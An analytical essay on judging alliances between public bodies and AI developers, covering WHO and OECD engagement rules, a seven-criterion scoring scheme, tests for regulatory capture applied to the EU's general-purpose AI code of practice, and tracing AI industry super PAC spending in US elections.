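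The recommendation's most useful idea is the decision "footprint", a public record of who tried to influence a decision, what they submitted and what officials did to include others. The OECD also calls for officials to seek out groups that would otherwise go unheard, and for an independent body that can impose sanctions. The recommendation allows exceptions for confidential and market-sensitive information.

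The recommendation deals with how people influence a decision and hardly at all with whether the decision is good, so a terrible deal could still have a perfect footprint. In *Designing Deliberative Lobbying*, Bitonti adds that disclosure alone does little about unequal power. Bitonti's remedies include a register of everyone with a stake in a decision, so that officials can see who is missing, and an online platform where interest groups and policymakers exchange arguments.

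The World Health Organization (WHO) has rules for judging the deal itself. Under WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), staff first investigate the outside organisation, including its funding and what it expects in return. They then assess the risks of the specific proposal. WHO may go ahead only if the benefits to public health and its own mandate outweigh the remaining risks and the time and expense. The listed risks are similar to those raised in the argument over "pope washing", and include whitewashing a company's image, appearing to endorse its products, and giving it an advantage over competitors.

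The framework covers free contributions but not ordinary purchasing, which has its own rules. This matters for AI because a free chatbot licence can create as much dependence as a paid one, yet public bodies often scrutinise what they buy more closely than what they accept as a gift. WHO's refusal to take staff on loan from private companies, however useful their expertise, is also relevant to AI.

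The framework leaves a lot to the judgement of WHO's staff. According to a critique published by G2H2, a Geneva network of health campaign groups, it draws a clear line around conflicts of interest only for tobacco and arms, the two industries WHO refuses to deal with at all.

Tobacco has much stricter rules. Article 5.3 of WHO's tobacco control convention obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. The convention had 183 parties in March 2026 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation*, 2026). Under WHO's implementation guidelines (2013), governments should reject partnerships and non-binding agreements with tobacco companies, refuse their help in drafting laws, and never accept a voluntary code as a substitute for enforceable rules. A health ministry following these guidelines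 would refuse to sign a memorandum like Britain's with OpenAI if the other party were a cigarette maker.

The Erb Principles approach the problem from the company's side. Business leaders drew them up with the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, which launched them in March 2023. *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (Lyon and Doty, 2023) begins with Milton Friedman's claim that a business's only social responsibility is to make profits within the rules of the game. It argues that this works only if business has no part in writing the rules, and that business is the dominant force in lobbying in the United States.

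Companies that follow the Erb Institute's *Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2022) make their political activities match their public commitments, including the activities of trade associations that act for them. An AI developer that called for regulation while its trade association worked to block it would breach the principles, but it would face few consequences because they are voluntary. Supporters can begin with any one of three steps, such as publicly banning the use of company funds for elections. The Good Lobby, a group that campaigns for fairer lobbying, gave the principles 116 points out of 200 in its scorecard, *Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2024), but they still ranked third among 27 standards.

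### When to exclude a company

Even under the tobacco guidelines, officials may meet cigarette companies when regulating them requires it, preferably in public. The guidelines rule out partnership, on the ground that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as the maker intends, so a successful health policy reduces sales. The industry also has a documented history of subverting health policy. And a ministry can demand by law almost everything it needs from a tobacco company.

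Most AI alliances are different because both sides can benefit. A tax office can want software that is both better and safer, and the developer can profit from selling it. Governments also need things that only developers can provide. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, such as researching how to control its models and submitting them for security tests before release. Many governments don't yet have the laws or the staff to compel any of this. The sensible default is therefore managed engagement, in which a public body works with a company under rules like WHO's.

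Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the most powerful AI would kill everyone will reasonably reject this default. If they are right, AI developers' conflict with the public interest is at least as irreconcilable as the tobacco industry's. Rules of engagement can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on what the technology will do.

A public body can also exclude a company from particular tasks while working with it on others. A developer might be a good partner for training teachers but a very bad one for drafting the law under which parents could sue it. The company can still share its expertise with legislators without writing the bill, and the Erb Principles treat supplying accurate information to elected representatives as a company's duty. WHO's hearings are a decent model. WHO invites all interested parties on the same terms, participants present evidence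 and answer questions, and WHO publishes their positions wherever possible.

Full exclusion makes sense when the company earns its money from what the public body exists to prevent, or when it has a record of deceiving regulators and the body can get what it needs elsewhere. For example, a child protection agency shouldn't ally with a company whose profits depend on the chatbot features the agency is trying to ban.

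### The seven criteria

The existing rules and the accounts of the public interest together yield seven criteria for judging an alliance. The examples marked "invented" are illustrations.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose with a measurable result | What should change for the public, by when, and who will measure it? | The agreement, a starting figure, progress reports | A hospital agrees to cut the wait for scan results from 20 days to 12 within two years, and the state auditor checks (invented) | Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, which has no sum of money and no deadline |
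| Additionality | What would have happened without the alliance? | Plans and budgets from before the talks, similar places with no deal | A developer gives state testers early access that it had refused to everyone else (invented) | A developer promises a data centre that it had already announced (invented) |
| Disclosure | Can an outsider work out who asked for what and who paid? | The agreement, meeting records, drafts, donations | A ministry publishes everything except security test results (invented) | Anthropic's demand for confidentiality about key aspects of its talks with religious scholars |
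| Enforceable obligations on the company | What does the company lose if it breaks its word? | Penalty and termination clauses, and who can use them | A ministry can withhold payment if the developer changes the model without notice (invented) | Britain's memorandum, which is voluntary |
| Retained independence | Can the public partner still criticise, investigate and refuse? | Gag clauses, share of budget, borrowed staff, conduct after signing | The Vatican, whose pope condemned machine-made art four months after sharing a platform with Anthropic | A regulator needs the developer's consent to publish test results (invented) |
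| Participation by affected people and rival firms | Could they have changed the terms? | Invitations, submissions, tender records, changes between drafts | The American Federation of Teachers, which brought in OpenAI as well as Microsoft so that training could use any company's tools | A city signs with one developer, and residents read about it in the newspaper (invented) |
| Tolerable exit cost | What would the public partner lose by leaving next year? | Notice periods, data formats, trials of other suppliers | A tax office runs a rival's model for one week every year (invented) | A benefits office keeps its case files in a format that only one developer's software can read (invented) |

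The requirement for a measurable result comes from WHO. Organisations in "official relations" with WHO must agree a three-year plan with objectives, publish the plan and report on progress every year. The result should be a benefit, not just an activity. The teachers' union can count the teachers it trains, but that doesn't measure whether anyone's lessons improved. The purpose must also be one people share as members of the public, as in Boot's civic account. Without that condition, an efficient programme for spying on journalists could pass all seven tests.

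Additionality applies Barry's point about comparison and is close to WHO's demand for a "clear benefit". It is the hardest criterion to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the parties had not signed. An honest estimate is usually a range, such as "between a third and two thirds of these jobs would have come anyway".

The OECD's footprint covers disclosure by the government side of the alliance, and the Erb Principles cover disclosure by the company, including the money it spends through trade associations. Security concerns can justify withholding some details, but rarely the names of who attended the meetings.

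The requirement that obligations be enforceable comes from the tobacco guidelines, but an assessor can adopt it without treating AI developers like cigarette makers. The obligations have to bind the company, since a contract that only obliges a ministry to pay is also enforceable. They can be enforced through fines or through the threat of losing a benefit. Under Ball's proposal, for example, developers that accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies would gain a valuable protection they could lose, against lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An assessor needs to test more closely whether a particular safety promise binds a company.

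The criterion of retained independence also comes mainly from WHO's framework. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, applies it to governments that own shares in AI companies and may therefore hesitate to investigate them. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and cap or suspend the voting rights. This criterion concerns the partner's freedom to act, and a separate test covers whether the company has already captured its regulator.

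The OECD and the Erb Principles support consulting a wide range of people, and Kalash adds open tenders. Rival firms act in their own interest, but they know the market and have a strong incentive to point out terms that favour one supplier. Consultation is easy to stage, so the best evidence that it was genuine is a clause that changed because of it.

Kalash also proposes the exit cost criterion, which concerns how difficult an alliance is to leave. He suggests requiring developers to keep critical public services running and to place safety documents or essential parts of a model in escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them if the developer fails. The aim is to keep the disruption of leaving tolerable, since losing anything useful causes some. Britain's memorandum does well on this criterion and on independence because it leaves ministers free to buy from other suppliers.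 Its commitments are weak, which makes it easy to leave but also leaves its purpose unclear.

### Adding up scores or setting minimums

There are two obvious ways to turn seven scores into a verdict. One is to add them up, weighted by importance, so that a high score can make up for a low one. The other is to set a minimum for each criterion, so that an alliance fails if it scores below any one of them.

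The two can lead to opposite verdicts on the same facts. In an invented example, a labour ministry uses a developer's model to sort benefit appeals and cut the backlog by half. The terms are public, and the developer pays a penalty if it misses the target. But the developer also pays the ministry's testing team, which may not publish criticism without the developer's consent. Scores run from 0 to 5 and the weights add up to 20, so the maximum total is 100 points.

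| Criterion (invented agreement) | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Additionality | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Disclosure | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Enforceable obligations | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Retained independence | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Participation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Exit cost | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **74** |

The agreement comfortably passes if the pass mark is 60, but it fails on independence if every criterion must score at least 2. Small changes to the weights don't affect either result. Independence's weight would have to rise from 15% to more than 37% to bring the total below 60, if the other weights shrank in proportion.

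The minimums give the better verdict in this case. The top score for a measurable result depends on the ministry's figures, and the people who check the model can't publish unfavourable findings. The low score for independence is therefore a reason to doubt some of the high scores, and a total doesn't reflect this. Totals can also hide a failure. The colour-coded graph in The Good Lobby's scorecards omits any category in which a standard got no points.

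But minimums have drawbacks too. The difference between a 1 and a 2 may depend on one assessor's mood, and an alliance that barely meets every minimum ranks above one that is excellent on six criteria and poor on a minor one. Seven minimums are also hard to meet together, and an assessor who fails nearly every alliance isn't much use. If an alliance had an 85% chance of meeting each minimum, independently of the others, it would meet all seven only about 32% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a well-run ministry tends to do well on several criteria at once.

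Combining minimum requirements with a weighing of benefits and risks works better, and WHO already does this. It always refuses a few things, such as tobacco money and staff on loan from companies, and weighs benefits against risks for everything else. For AI alliances, disclosure and retained independence should always have minimums, because the evidence on the other criteria depends on them. Enforceable obligations need a minimum when the company receives something that the public can't easily take back, such as land or protection from lawsuits. Exit cost needs a minimum when people rely on the service every day. Neither of these two minimums is needed for an activity such as a seminar with a bishop. The assessor can then use a weighted total to compare the alliances that meet the minimums.

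Minimum scores also show negotiators what to fix. If the labour ministry paid its own testers and removed the consent clause, the agreement's score for independence might rise from 1 to 4. This would add only nine points to the total, but the agreement would then pass by either method.

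## Testing whether the company is shaping the rules

A public body that is free to refuse a company can still write the rules the company wants. Good evidence may have persuaded its officials, or they may have heard from hardly anyone but the company. An assessor therefore has to test separately for regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers public rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own.

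### How the theory of capture developed

In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to control the commission, though Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that scholars have repeatedly cited it as evidence that they did.

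The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a theory in 1971. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the idea to his observation that the power of the state is a potential resource or threat to every industry, which gives companies a reason to seek control of it. He concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can keep newcomers out of a trade and let the people already in it charge more.

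Stigler also told researchers to find a rule's real purpose by looking at who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that researchers will always find a winner this way, because every rule moves money from somebody to somebody else. For example, a law requiring seat belts is good for companies that make them, no matter who asked for the law.

Carpenter and Moss think this way of reasoning has produced far too many diagnoses of regulatory capture. In one celebrated case, the US Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and many writers attributed the refusal to existing stations keeping out rivals. Carpenter and Moss report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a later examination of the records found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the refusal too, because it kept costs down and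 protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

Stigler expected an industry to seek rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think companies now more often try to weaken rules or their enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Officials can also be captured without being offered anything. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, officials who spend years with an industry adopt its view of the world and sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

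Capture can also be weak or strong. Moss and Carpenter write a regulation's benefits as B, its costs as K and the loss that capture causes as C. In the simplest version, the public is still better off with the regulation as long as B − K − C is above zero. Suppose a rule on testing AI models brings benefits worth €100 million a year and costs €60 million (invented figures). If lobbying for exemptions removes €25 million of the benefits, the public still gains €15 million, so capture is weak. Capture is strong if lobbying removes €50 million, because the public then loses €10 million.

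Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare. The remedy for weak capture is to close the exemptions, because scrapping the rule would leave the public worse off and might be what the company wanted.

### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture:

1. **A defensible account of the public interest.** The person making the claim has to say what policy would have served the public, precisely enough for a critic to show that the account is wrong.
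2. **A shift in policy.** The rule or its enforcement has to have moved away from that account and towards what the industry wanted.
3. **Action by the industry that caused the shift.** Companies have to have pushed for the change on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations of capture fail because they don't show that the company's influence caused the policy. Showing that the company had a motive isn't enough, since every company wants to avoid costs, and neither is showing that it benefited. Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old US airline regulator, probably comes closest to fully demonstrating capture, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

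They admit that such a demanding test will miss some real cases, and accept this because they think false alarms are more common. That is reasonable for scholars but harder for a journalist or legislator to accept, because companies do much of their lobbying in private, and the more they hide, the less likely the test is to detect capture. An assessor can address this by reporting whether the evidence shows that a company had access to officials, influenced a decision or captured the policy. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. Capture also has to be consistent or repeated, so one bad clause doesn't establish it.

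### What studies of AI policy have found

For their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and asked which channels of influence mattered most. The experts were mostly American and included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
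| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell lawmakers that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers as the only people who understand AI |
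| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider. It is especially hard to detect with the three-part test because it can happen without any change to a draft. If a company persuades officials to start from its own safety policy, the first draft may already suit it.

The figures measure expert opinion and are weak evidence of how well each channel works. Wei and colleagues showed the interviewees a list of channels before asking which were relevant, so many interviewees may have recognised agenda-setting rather than thought of it themselves. The sample wasn't random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured US policy on these models. They also named 14 goals for regulating AI, and only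 preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. People who disagree about the goals of regulation will also disagree about whether anyone has captured it.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that a majority worried that industry would get weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. That fits corrosive capture much better than Stigler's original theory.

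Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. They conclude that policymakers should treat capture by the AI industry as an emergency.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, so the number 249 is not a measure of it. The number also depends heavily on the choice of articles. They drew the first 25 at random from a collection that researchers had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits, selected partly by words in the headlines. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second.

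Coding the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed in part on 44 and not at all on 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another team might still arrive at a different one.

Some of the mechanisms aren't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense either. Breaking copyright law, for example, is serious, but it doesn't change the law or, by itself, how the authorities enforce it. The list is most useful as a reminder of where to look, and an assessor shouldn't treat a high count as proof of capture.

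A third study looked at what companies tell regulators in public. US agencies usually have to invite comments before they make a rule, and one worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They removed short comments and duplicates, then used AI models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

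Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of it. Thirteen of the 38 were campaign groups and ten were businesses.

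This is good evidence that companies don't dominate through the volume of research they cite in public comments, but it doesn't show that they lack influence. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and they point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings. A company that can explain its position to officials in private may not need to cite research in a public comment.

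### How to trace a change in the rules

An assessor can compare successive drafts of a rule, list every change of substance and note whether it made the rule stricter or weaker. The assessor can then look for the same request in company submissions from before the change. A specific match is stronger evidence than a general one, because almost any weakening of a rule matches a request to "reduce burdens". If a company asks for a threshold to move from one unusual figure to another and the next draft contains the new figure, coincidence is much less likely.

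Trade associations' submissions belong in the comparison too. Some experts in the study by Wei and colleagues said large companies have more control over what these associations say, and that officials may then mistake one company's position for a consensus. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cite legal and government sources much more often than businesses do. A company's own comment may therefore not contain the most detailed version of its case.

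The list of a company's requests should include those that officials refused. A company that got three of its 40 requests looks powerful in an article that mentions only those three. An official acknowledgement of a request doesn't count as a success. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 US federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

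The next question is who else wanted the change. Asking it would have prevented historians' mistake about the radio commission. If consumer groups and independent researchers asked for the same change, a company's request does little to explain why it was made. The strongest evidence of influence on the rules is a change that only one company or industry sought, that other groups opposed, and that officials can't explain.

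Meeting logs can help show whether the company had a chance to influence the change. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with industry. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Such totals show whom officials hear from most, but they can't explain a change to a particular clause. For that, the assessor needs to find a meeting on the relevant subject, held after the draft with the stricter wording and before the draft without it. Even a complete log can miss phone calls and social events.

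Records of job moves need dates as well. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry. They said he co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

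Neither story proves that an official made a decision in exchange for a job. People move between government and industry partly because few others understand the subject, and governments benefit from hiring them. An assessor should find out when the job talks began, compare the official's decisions before and after that date, and see whether colleagues who had no job offer decided differently. The assessor should also check who pays for advisers inside government, because companies have funded some of these posts.

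The last step is to look for other causes, such as an election, a court ruling, pressure from a foreign government or the correction of an obvious mistake. Donations to candidates may also give a company influence and need a separate investigation.

### Did companies weaken Europe's code of practice?

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators introduced this concept late and left the duties rather vague, so they provided for a code of practice to fill in the details. The code is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the law.

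Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. In December, Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that an early draft went beyond the AI Act and disproportionately burdened American companies. Early in 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* later quoted.

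The third draft, published in March 2025, made some tests of AI models voluntary. Current and former lawmakers protested in a letter that this could let developers with extreme political positions distort European elections. The human rights group WITNESS and other organisations complained that the draft also moved away from having outsiders evaluate models by default.

The three-part test applies to the tests that became voluntary. The AI Act is a good source for an account of the public interest because elected legislators passed it. Its stated aims, which Birhane and colleagues quote, include a high level of protection for democracy and fundamental rights. By that account, voters have an interest in somebody checking whether a widely used model could distort an election, even if its developer would rather skip the check.

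There are two possible objections to this account. If the Chamber of Commerce was right that the early draft demanded more than the Act does, a weaker draft may have been closer to what the legislators chose. And if nobody knew how to test for such effects reliably, a compulsory test would have produced paperwork and little protection. A lawyer could check the first objection and a testing specialist the second, and Carpenter and Moss want an account of the public interest to be checkable in this way.

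The shift towards industry is fairly clear. The lawmakers' letter and WITNESS's complaint both describe a loosening of requirements. The first name on the letter was Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act.

Industry also clearly acted before the March draft, through the Chamber's objections and Meta's paper. Euronews (2025) reported an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which used interviews and lobbying papers to argue that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. These groups exist to expose corporate lobbying, and companies often dispute their findings. For example, Apple, Snap and TikTok rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory in a separate dispute recorded by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But a quotation from Meta's own paper is good evidence of what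 Meta wanted.

It is much less certain that the lobbying caused the change. Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the code. Benifei gave Fortune (2025) another explanation, the political climate. The Trump administration was hostile to European technology rules, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked them in Paris that February. This doesn't entirely clear the companies, since they may have encouraged the administration's hostility, but that claim would need its own evidence.

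The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but the press reported it in late April, so it probably came too late to affect the March draft. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. That access could help explain the final text, but not a change made in March.

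A third possible cause is that the code is voluntary. A code that the biggest developers refuse to sign achieves little, so the drafters had a reason to soften it even if nobody lobbied them. The softening would count as action by the industry if companies deliberately used the threat of refusing, but not if the drafters merely guessed what companies would accept. Meta still refused to sign in July. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did sign.

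The evidence therefore suggests that companies probably influenced the change, but it does not establish capture. The change matched the general direction of what companies wanted, and human rights groups opposed it. However, the evidence includes neither a specific request to make these tests voluntary nor an explanation from any of the 13 experts of why they became voluntary. It is also unclear whether the shift was consistent. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each stage of drafting weakened the code, while WITNESS gave the finished version some credit for progress.

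If this was capture, it was probably weak. The final code still calls for companies to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, so abolishing it would be an odd remedy. The next step is to examine how companies apply the code, because a company that failed to change its wording may still influence how it is interpreted. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an August 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that technology companies have an increasingly important role in implementing the rules that govern them.

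### When industry influence is useful

Officials who never spoke to developers would write bad rules. They need to know what a test costs, how long it takes and whether it detects anything, and often only the companies have tried it. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that when a subject is complex, policy can seem to favour industry even though regulators are pursuing the public interest, because they depend on companies for information and have to accept some bias with it. The resulting policy may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

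The same person often brings both expertise and self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials who now worked for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Somebody else therefore needs to be able to check what the company says. Moss and Carpenter suggest that agencies cultivate independent experts and appoint devil's advocates. If an agency has nobody who could have spotted a false claim, its agreement with a company is very weak evidence that the company was right.

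Companies sometimes ask for regulation both to protect the public and to gain an advantage. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of "bootleggers and Baptists" to show how these two motives can support the same law. In parts of the United States, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from these laws because the legal shops had to close. A single AI developer can have both motives. Its staff may sincerely fear what the technology could do, and its finance department may notice that a testing requirement would hurt a smaller rival more.

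The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues disagreed about how often this happens. One thought that some companies really want public health and safety to be a priority. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. A third doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier, since training a leading model might already cost a billion dollars.

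An assessor can learn more from the details of a proposal than from guesses about sincerity. The assessor can ask whether the company would have to change its own conduct, whether it would accept a version that exempts small firms or makes the tests cheaper for them, and whether its private lobbying matches its public position. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But a rule that protects the public at a reasonable cost isn't capture just because a company profits from it.

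Regulation also gives companies something to capture. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour big incumbents, because a few companies have a great deal at stake while each member of the public loses too little to organise against them. He prefers general law, such as the law on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which covers everyone and doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Ball doubts that a single central regulator would work well, partly for political reasons, and prefers several competing private overseers.

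These are good reasons to be careful about how a regulator is set up, but they don't show that doing without one is safer. General law often applies only after somebody has been hurt, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic. The absence of rules may also be the result of lobbying, as the idea of corrosive capture implies. Private overseers have weaknesses too. Some of the experts warned Wei and colleagues that auditors may depend on the companies they audit, and Carpenter and Moss describe banks arranging their business to fall under the least demanding regulator. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. A key test of any such scheme is whether a developer that gets a bad report can switch to another overseer.

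## Tracing election spending and paid partners

AI developers can influence a rule before anyone drafts it, by spending money to help elect the people who will write it. Comparing drafts can't detect this influence, so an assessor has to trace the election spending. US filings make some of the money easy to trace, but some passes through organisations that don't have to name their donors.

### From an advertisement back to a donor

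Super PACs pay for independent expenditures, which are mostly advertisements for or against a candidate, made without the involvement of that candidate's campaign. Under the rules in FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report this spending within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000 for an election, and within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last few weeks before the vote. Molly White, a technology writer, runs a tracker based on these filings. One of its pages, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, lists, for example, $5.2 million from two super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina's 2026 Senate race.

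The next step is to look up who funds those committees. American Mission raised only $250,000 from outside donors but spent $16.3 million, because the main committee in its network, Leading the Future, passes money to the others. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to American Mission and Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic candidates.

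Leading the Future's own filings list its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Leading the Future pools these gifts, so nobody can say whose money paid for which advertisement.

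An assessor can easily count the same dollar twice, because committees report an independent expenditure within a day or two and again in their next regular report, and a transfer between two committees appears in the accounts of both. Totals published a day apart can also differ. The day after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put AI spending on Graham at nearly $4.1 million. A day later, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put it at $4.8 million. Late filings and different choices of committee could explain such gaps, so an assessor should note the date and the committees next to every total.

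### Where the trail ends

Election money often can't be traced past a nonprofit. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains that social welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, can buy political advertising or give to super PACs as long as politics isn't their main activity. The public can look up what the organisation spent, but not who gave it the money. Both main AI networks have a nonprofit of this kind.

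Donors can also hide their identity by giving through newly formed companies. A limited liability company that gives to a super PAC must tell the committee whom to attribute the money to. But the committee only has to make "best efforts" to get this information, and sending the donor a form is enough, according to the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025). Campaign Legal Center's *5 Ways Secret Money Makes Its Way into our Elections* describes donors who use shell companies to conceal the source of a contribution.

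The dispute over Leading the Future's use of new companies is about where its money went. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter election laws, filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs in the network. The complaint alleges that each directed more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations were registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. By late October the network had routed more than $30 million through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

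The donors are public in this case, but the firms that made the advertisements and contacted voters are not. Their names would help show whether any of them also worked for a candidate the super PAC supports, which would be a reason to look for illegal coordination. The complaint is only an allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Federal filings also leave out state elections. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed PAC spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centres and officials have clashed over how to regulate the centres. Anyone judging Meta's alliances would miss this money without the state's own records.

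### Two networks, compared on the same terms

Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Public First, launched some months later to counter it, supports stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The figures below come from White's tracker, which covers the second network in Citation Needed's *Public First*.

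| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed receipts | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Largest personal gifts | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $1 million; five other Anthropic employees, $2.15 million together |
| Associated nonprofit | Build American AI, donors undisclosed | Public First Action, donors undisclosed except Anthropic, which says it gave $40 million |
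| Election spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Share spent for or against Democrats | 50% | 67% |
| Share spent for or against Republicans | 50% | 32% |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Company gifts and personal gifts need separate entries. The tracker groups donations by employer, so the Brockmans' $25 million appears under OpenAI and the gifts from Amodei and his colleagues appear under Anthropic. A reader could easily conclude that the companies made these gifts. The distinction matters because the ban on super PAC gifts from federal contractors doesn't cover their executives, and because a company's board can be asked to explain a company gift. But personal gifts can still cause trouble for the employer. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's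 staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million and called the matter a distraction.

Anthropic's company money went to the nonprofit, and many people misunderstood what it was for. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* described the first gift as money for candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that the company had barred the gift's use in federal elections. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said neither gift could be used to help or defeat any candidate at any level of government.

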